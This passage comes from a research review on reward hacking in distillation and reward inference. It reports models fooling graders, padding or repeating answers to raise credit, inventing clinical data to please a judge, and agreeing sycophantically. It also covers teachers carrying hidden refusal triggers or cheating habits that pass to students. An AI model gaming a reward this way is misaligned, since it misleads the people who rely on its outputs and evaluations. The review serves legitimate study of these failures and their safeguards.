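The number γ is at most 1, and τ is 0.007. When the teacher's probability for a token is 10 per cent higher than the student's, q is about 0.5, and when it is twice as high, q is practically zero. So the student extrapolates only where its probability has nearly reached the teacher's, and imitates the teacher elsewhere.

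REOPD scored 47.66 per cent on mathematics, against 47.47 for a fixed λ of 1.25. The difference is about seven answers in 3,840, too small to mean much. The filter seems to matter, because the score fell to 43.39 when Sun and colleagues removed q and kept the rest of the method. REOPD came close to or slightly beat the best fixed λ in all four of their settings without a separate search for each, which is probably its main practical advantage.

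The filter protects the student from odd probability ratios, but q measures agreement, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect cases where student and teacher are both wrong. For example, suppose a teacher has learned to fool a bad grader and the student has learned the trick from it. The two will agree closely on the tokens that make up the trick, so q will be near 1 and REOPD will extrapolate those tokens at almost full strength.

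### Students that start out better than their teachers

The largest study of on-policy distillation so far kept λ at 1 and varied the sizes of the models. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired each of five teachers with each of five students, all Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their gold score was accuracy on 6,300 new mathematics problems, and their proxy was the average reward per token implied by the teacher's probabilities. In all 25 pairs, accuracy at first rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting student.

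Every student larger than its teacher peaked above the teacher's score. The smallest teacher scored 39.8 per cent and its 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7, but the student had most of that lead before distillation. When Bao and colleagues trained the same student to copy the small teacher's written answers, its accuracy fell by 32 points to near the teacher's level, so it must have started at a little over 70 per cent. On-policy distillation added only a few points. Reinforcement learning directly on the large student worked better than distillation from any weak teacher.

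Wherever accuracy later declined, the proxy kept rising. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that the student was over-optimising the implicit reward and not merely imitating the teacher too closely. The two are difficult to separate in ordinary distillation, because the reward for a token is ln(π_T / π), and its average is highest when the student and teacher are identical. A 14-billion-parameter student that converged completely on its teacher would have the best possible proxy score and an accuracy of 39.8 per cent. The clearest declines came with the smallest teacher, as one would expect if the students were slowly becoming more like it.

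In either case, the inferred reward had stopped agreeing with the training reward, which is estimation error. The training reward itself was not the problem, because it came from checking the teachers' answers, and the gold score used much the same check.

Bao and colleagues' other method reduces this problem. It rewards each token by ln(π_T / π_B), the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. The best student for this reward keeps its own knowledge and adds the teacher's change to it, so it isn't drawn towards the teacher's low score. This student reached a higher peak in 12 of 17 pairs, and it led by two to four points with the smallest teacher. An observer who has the learner from both before and after training can therefore infer a more useful reward than one who has only the finished learner.

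A teacher's accuracy poorly predicted how accurate its student would become. One 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, itself trained by distillation, scored 53.0 per cent. Its 3-billion-parameter student peaked at 60.4 per cent, slightly below the 61.4 per cent that an identical student reached with the smallest teacher.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. The most capable of their four teachers was the worst one for a small Qwen3 student, which stayed at around 2 per cent on AIME 2025. With this teacher, the average of ln(π_T / π) was lower on the student's correct answers than on its incorrect ones, so the student got more credit, on average, for wrong answers.

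Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) explain how a good teacher can produce such a bad signal in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*. The value of a step depends on who has to finish the work. Suppose a student can continue a proof by a clumsy method, which it completes 60 per cent of the time, or by an elegant one, which it completes 20 per cent of the time. If it chooses each half the time, it succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts. The teacher is good at the elegant method and chooses it 80 per cent of the time. A student that chose it as often, without getting better at completing either method, would succeed in only 28 per cent of its attempts.

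Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the student's next-token probabilities move slightly towards the teacher's, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the credit ln(π_T / π) and the student's own chance of success after each token. When the covariance is negative, moving towards the teacher makes the student worse at the task. The share of correct answers in the grader example began to fall for a similar reason.

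Their remedy is to check the student's final answer and give more weight to the teacher's corrections that agree with the outcome. This beat ordinary distillation by an average of 3.5 points for one student and 2.4 for another across seven mathematics benchmarks. The check works because it brings back the training reward, which the teacher's probabilities represent imperfectly, but it would also bring back any loophole in that reward.

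### Collapse into repetition

Distillation can also go wrong far more visibly. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful run with one that collapsed, again with λ at 1. In the successful run, a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned from a teacher that had started as the same model, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent. In the other run, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model without any instruction tuning:

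| | Accuracy | Responses that hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell smoothly and accuracy rose, so those two curves alone suggested a modest success. But an observer who ranked later checkpoints as better would have concluded that the trainer wanted answers that never end.

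The cause was present before training. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses into ten groups by the average credit the teacher's probabilities gave them. In the successful pair, responses in the groups with the most credit were shorter and more often correct. In the other pair, responses in the top groups were longer and more repetitive, and hardly any were correct. Training then made those responses more common.

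A teacher that almost never repeats itself can still score repetition highly, and *Mismatch Matters*, another paper from 2026, has a plausible explanation. A language model that has just read the same sentence many times will assign a high probability to seeing it again. When the researchers gave the teacher and the student repeated text, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. *Mismatch Matters* describes this as apparent agreement, because the models make similar predictions about what comes next even though neither should be writing such text.

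A student can also gain credit by changing the length of its answer. Wang and colleagues point out that training often averages the credit over all the tokens in an answer. If 100 tokens of bad reasoning have an average credit of −0.5, and the student adds 900 filler tokens with a credit of about zero, the average rises to about −0.05, although the reasoning is no better. A student may also shorten its answer by writing a safe opening line that the teacher would have written too, then stopping before the difficult part. In both cases, Wang and colleagues saw the credit go up while accuracy went down.

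This is an unusually pure case of estimation error. No trainer rewarded repetition, and the teacher did not produce it. The teacher's probabilities were a reasonable guide to quality on the kind of text it normally writes, but a terrible one on this student's text. The two models in the collapsed run were also not the start and end of one training run, so the ratio of their probabilities was not a clean measure of anyone's reward.

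Cui and colleagues found two ways to repair the damage without changing the teacher. When they ignored responses that hit the length limit, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent, even though only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. When they started from a student that had first learned to write ordinary worked solutions, the collapse never happened and accuracy reached 16.4 per cent. This student seldom wrote repetitive text, so there was little of it to reinforce. Both repairs rely on somebody knowing that endless repetition is bad. That is easy in this case, but a confident answer with a subtle mistake would be much harder to filter out.

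In the successful runs, Cui and colleagues found that distillation made the right answer more frequent on AIME problems that the original student already solved occasionally. They found no problem that a distilled student could solve and the original could not, after giving the original up to 1,024 attempts at each doubtful one. Wang and colleagues report much the same. This resembles the correction of scattered mistakes described in the previous section. Both papers set λ to 1, so extrapolation might still allow a student to solve new problems.

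### Teachers with a known flaw

None of these experiments used a teacher whose reward was deliberately easy to game. A direct test would be to train such a teacher, distil it with several values of λ, and record both the flawed reward and a gold score. No published experiment appears to do this, but *Diff Mining* (2026) cites related 2025 work by Anthropic and by the interpretability company Goodfire on amplifying the differences between two models. Goodfire used this method to look for rare undesired behaviour. Extrapolation can make a rare flaw common, as in the grader example, so it might be a good way to find one before anyone relies on the model.

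*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closest to the direct test. The researchers train models on a proxy reward and keep a true reward for evaluation, so they can detect cheating. They took models that had not learned to cheat under this training, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 distilled examples, and trained them on the proxy again. Only 1.2 per cent of the examples, fewer than 200, showed cheating, but they had a large effect on the models' later behaviour. The trainer's reward was wrong in this case, and further optimisation made the consequences worse. But the later training used the proxy itself, not a reward inferred from a teacher, so the result is only indirect evidence about extrapolation.

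Other experiments test whether a student picks up a teacher's flaw at all. In *Imprinting* (2026), the researchers gave some teachers a disposition to accept harm and others to avoid it, and students took on their teacher's disposition while learning an ordinary task. Rare flaws may spread less easily. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every request. Students that learned from the teacher's written output picked up little of this behaviour, while students that learned from its full probabilities could pick up substantially more. On-policy distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities, but only on text the student writes, so a flaw with a rare trigger might never come up.

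*Countdown-Code* already includes the two rewards needed for a direct test. Researchers could train one teacher on the proxy and another on the true reward, then distil each with λ at 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2. Noise and estimation error would affect both sets of students, so if only the proxy-trained teacher's students cheated more as λ increased, that would be good evidence that extrapolation was enlarging the trainer's mistake. The runs would have to be long enough for rare cheating to grow, and the researchers would need to count the cheating directly instead of relying on accuracy.

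## What an observer would need to recover the intended goal

The observer needs information from outside the record to tell whether the CoastRunners trainer was skilful and wanted the boat to hit targets, or was careless and wanted it to finish the race. That information could include the situations the trainer had in mind when choosing the reward, or the trainer's opinion of what the boat then did.

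### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to use the first kind of information. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward has no penalty for lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight in.

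A reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the terrain Alice had in mind. Her reward is therefore no evidence that she considers lava harmless, though it is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass.

The method assumes that trainers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own standards, in the environment they have in mind. Let w̃ be the feature weights the trainer wrote, w\* the weights that express the intended goal, and M̃ that environment. Let φ̃ be the feature totals that an agent with reward w̃ would collect there on average. The probability that a trainer with goal w\* would write w̃ is

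P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) = exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

where Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the trainer could have written. The number β represents the trainer's skill. At zero the trainer picks a reward at random, and at high values almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

If M̃ contains no lava, the lava total is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight then has no effect on either exponential, so the observer's beliefs about it don't change.

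The written weights affect the result only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce. So if an observer has to infer the training reward, a mistake that would not change an agent's behaviour in M̃, such as adding a shaping bonus that cancels out, does not affect the result.

### Planning for the worst plausible goal

The result is a range of possible goals, and an agent still has to decide what to do. Maximising the average of the goals would ignore the uncertainty, since the average is just one more reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the trajectory ξ whose worst score is highest:

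ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

Taking the minimum separately at each step gave better results. With one minimum for the whole trajectory, a single sampled goal has to assign low reward to every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample is unlikely to contain such a goal.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. If standing still counts as zero, the robot will refuse any trip that scores below zero under even one sampled goal. Setting zero at the average behaviour in the training environment worked best in the tests, because a robot in doubt then does something like what it did there.

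"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The paper compares this to a racing game, where points and winning can go together until the agent finds a loophole. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than a robot that maximised the written reward, both in this version and in one where the designer had left lava out.

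In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, with no indicator for lava. The method still worked well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because a lava cell labelled "target" appears rewarding.

The experiments used simulated designers and rewards that were weighted sums of features. The robot's caution also doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava.

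### One level up

Alice's robot has her reward in front of it, whereas the observer of a learning record has to infer the reward first. The two inferences can be combined:

P(w\* | record) = Σ P(w\* | w̃, M̃) P(w̃ | record)

The sum is over possible training rewards. Inverse reward design could supply the first factor, and a method such as LOGEL could supply the second. The formula assumes that the record provides evidence about the intended goal only through the training reward.

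*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to the second factor for language models. Bou and colleagues compare a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning to infer a probability distribution over training rewards, which they narrow over five rounds of data. A model trained on the average reward inferred after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did. Measuring how uncertain the inferred reward is before optimising it is therefore useful. But Bou and colleagues judge success against the toxicity classifier that the trainer used, so all their uncertainty is about the training reward.

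Nobody seems to have tested the two steps together, but the boat example can show how they would work. Suppose the observer has correctly inferred that the trainer rewarded targets. The trainer could have rewarded either targets or progress round the course, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be the real goal. Dividing the number of targets by 60 makes the best possible score 1 under either goal.

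If the trainer was imagining a course with no lagoon, either reward would have produced a boat that finishes the race. A trainer with either goal would then choose each reward half the time, so the choice of reward leaves the odds between the two goals even. Looping in the lagoon scores 0.8 lower than finishing if the trainer wanted the race finished and 0.75 higher if the trainer wanted targets hit. With finishing as the zero point, the cautious plan is to finish the race, because looping could score below zero.

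If the trainer knew about the lagoon, they could have predicted that rewarding targets would produce looping. With β = 5, a trainer who wanted the race finished would choose that reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.02, while one who wanted targets hit would choose it with probability 0.98. The observer should now be 98 per cent sure that the goal was to hit targets.

The training reward is the same in both cases, and the opposite conclusions come entirely from what the observer believes about the trainer.

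### What the observer has to know about the trainer

M̃ has to be the environment the trainer had in mind, which may differ from the one the learner trained in. In CoastRunners the lagoon was there all along, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The record contains only the actual course. An observer who used that course as M̃ would treat the boat's looping as behaviour the trainer had wanted, and would become more confident of the wrong goal than if they had never tried to infer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* lists inverse reward design among the methods that assume the given reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour. The method is therefore better suited to flaws that stay hidden during training, like Alice's, than to flaws that appear in the record.

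A careless trainer causes a different problem. With β = 0.5 in the example, the observer who thinks the trainer knew about the lagoon is only 60 per cent sure that the goal was targets. The observer cannot estimate β from the boat's behaviour, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

The observer also needs to know which other rewards the trainer could have chosen. If the game's score was the only reward the trainer could easily use, Z has a single term and the probability of choosing the score is 1 under every goal, so the choice gives no evidence about which goal the trainer had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about the available choices in robots that learn from human feedback, and finds that some kinds neither help nor hurt on average.

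Finally, the trainer may have had false beliefs about what the agent can do. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some flawed rewards to such beliefs and uses these possible causes to choose questions that would reveal the original intent.

Published papers often omit this kind of information. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only one of the ten papers it examined thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Eight research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent's behaviour was satisfactory. This is mildly encouraging for inverse reward design, because a reward tuned this way probably does produce behaviour its designers like, at least in the situations they checked.

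An observer can learn more from a trainer who wrote several rewards. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people design a separate reward for each environment, then multiplied the likelihoods to infer one common goal. In tests with a grid world and a robot arm, this took people 51 per cent less time than designing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting plans had 70 per cent less regret in new environments. Participants in the grid-world study were trying to reproduce a trajectory that the researchers showed them, so the study didn't measure how well people can express goals of their own. Still, if the boat's trainer had rewarded lap times in another racing game, an observer with both records would have good reason to doubt that hitting the targets was the trainer's goal.

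### Adding one human comparison

It may be easier to ask the trainer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets for Alice. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 non-stop flight, and never notices that she has left out overnight flights. Her final reward shows only which ticket was best. To learn her preference about overnight flights, the program asks her to compare two worse options, a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one, and she chooses the $8 flight.

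In simulations, asking a few small questions like this led to better decisions in new situations than inverse reward design alone. But Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers, and the method cannot find the weight of a feature that never occurs in training.

The boat needs only one such question. The trajectory before it found the lagoon completed 0.7 of the course and hit 12 targets, and the later one completed 0.2 and hit 40. Someone who knows the race is supposed to be finished will prefer the earlier one, which requires

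0.7w₁ + 12w₂ > 0.2w₁ + 40w₂

or w₁ > 56w₂. Time ranking required w₁ < 56w₂, so no weights satisfy both. More features would not help, because any reward at all has to rank one trajectory above the other. If the answer is right, the boat's progress at that point was not progress towards the intended goal.

The observer can keep both pieces of evidence, because the time ranking is about the training reward and the person's answer is about the intended goal. They conflict only if the observer assumes that the training reward and the intended goal are the same.

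The observer can also use the answer to decide what to do next. If the person agrees that the first four trajectories were getting better, then of the weights that fit these judgements, only those with a ratio between 56 and 56.25 still favour looping over finishing.

If the person answers wrongly one time in ten, and the observer starts with even odds on the two goals, one answer moves the odds to 9 to 1, and a second independent answer that agrees moves them to 81 to 1. A thousand more checkpoints from the lagoon would not change the odds.

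### Which behaviour to ask about

A question about the boat's first two trajectories would not have helped identify the intended goal, because the second is better under both goals. The best questions are about behaviour that would be ranked differently under the possible goals, and a record that stops early may not include any such behaviour.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write clinical notes, using another model to judge completeness. The judge gave credit for recording vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the note-writing model had invented them. Before training, only 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

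The researchers then revised the judge's instructions using eight notes, each scored by a stronger model that stood in for a physician. They drew the notes for one version from the untrained model, and those for the other from a model already optimised for the judge, giving extra weight to that model's less likely outputs. The table shows the results after 128 training updates with each revised judge.

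| | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with optimised notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The same pattern appeared in a test of sycophancy, where the judge favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Optimising for the judge raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The error rate was still above 33 per cent after 256 labels on typical answers, but 256 labels on the answers that optimisation favours reduced it to 2.1 per cent.

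An observer of a learner could do something similar by optimising the inferred reward in a simulator and then asking people about the results. The method's theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the true reward, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that one typically can't verify this.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the same idea to a reward that somebody has already written. The method trains an agent on this proxy reward, collects preferences between the agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. It is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it agrees with the preferences and, where they disagree, to favour lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising the reward of the preferred one. That suits the boat, because its problem is that looping scores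 too high. In one test, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block a motorway's entry ramp. The preferences came from the true reward, so the experiments show that accurate preferences can repair a proxy, but they don't test how accurate people's preferences would be.

### Other safeguards

Safeguards against a flawed reward do different jobs. Some correct the reward, while others only limit what happens when an agent optimises it.

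| Safeguard | Inherited error | Estimation error | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data from the learner | No effect | Reduces it | Little effect on a proxy's flaws |
| Inverse reward design with cautious planning | Allows for it, if the trainer's reward worked where intended | No effect | Limits it |
| Human comparisons of optimised behaviour | Reduce it | Can reduce it | Limit it |
| Checking a gold score | Reduces it only if used to correct the reward | Same | Limits it |
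| Stopping early | No effect | No effect | Limits it |
| Penalising departure from observed behaviour | No effect | No effect | Limits it, if that behaviour was acceptable |

A gold score is useful only if it measures something the trainer didn't reward. In the case where some wrong answers could fool the grader, an independent check would have shown the observer where to stop raising the scaling factor. Stopping there limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward. Adding the failures to the reward's training data would also reduce the inherited error.

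Good gold scores are hard to find, even with the trainer's help. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed driving rewards over four rounds, using methods that proposed new environments to consider. The researchers had no true reward for comparison, so they counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and driving off the track. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric that compares a person's preferences over behaviour with those a reward implies, but warns that it may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

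The checks should also include new situations, because even a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong aim, as in CoinRun.

An observer can stop early without new information by picking a modest limit, but that limit is a guess. The Goodhart stopping rule makes the guess more precise, but it requires a bound on how far the proxy is from the goal. The filters that helped language-model students, such as REOPD's limit on extrapolation and the masking of overlong responses, address only noise and estimation error.

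Penalties for departing from observed behaviour have a clearer justification. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. They scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. If a new policy's average proxy reward is G, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

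rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

where χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. With G = 2 and χ² = 5, the guaranteed gain is 1.36 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4 the bound is −0.12, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. Maximising this bound gave better worst-case results than an earlier penalty, but planning for every reward with the right correlation can make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only weighted sums of known features, which helps if the features are the right ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a more local approach and weakens updates where the reward is likely to be wrong.

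The guarantee requires the observer to know r, and it covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy wouldn't do. Over the boat's first four trajectories, the correlation between course completed and targets hit is 0.998. These trajectories don't include the lagoon, so an observer who relied on that figure might wrongly conclude that the proxy was almost perfect and hardly needed a penalty. Adding the lagoon trajectory changes the correlation to −0.13. But by then the lagoon is part of the observed behaviour, and if the observer uses the latest checkpoints as the reference policy, the penalty will discourage the new boat from leaving it.
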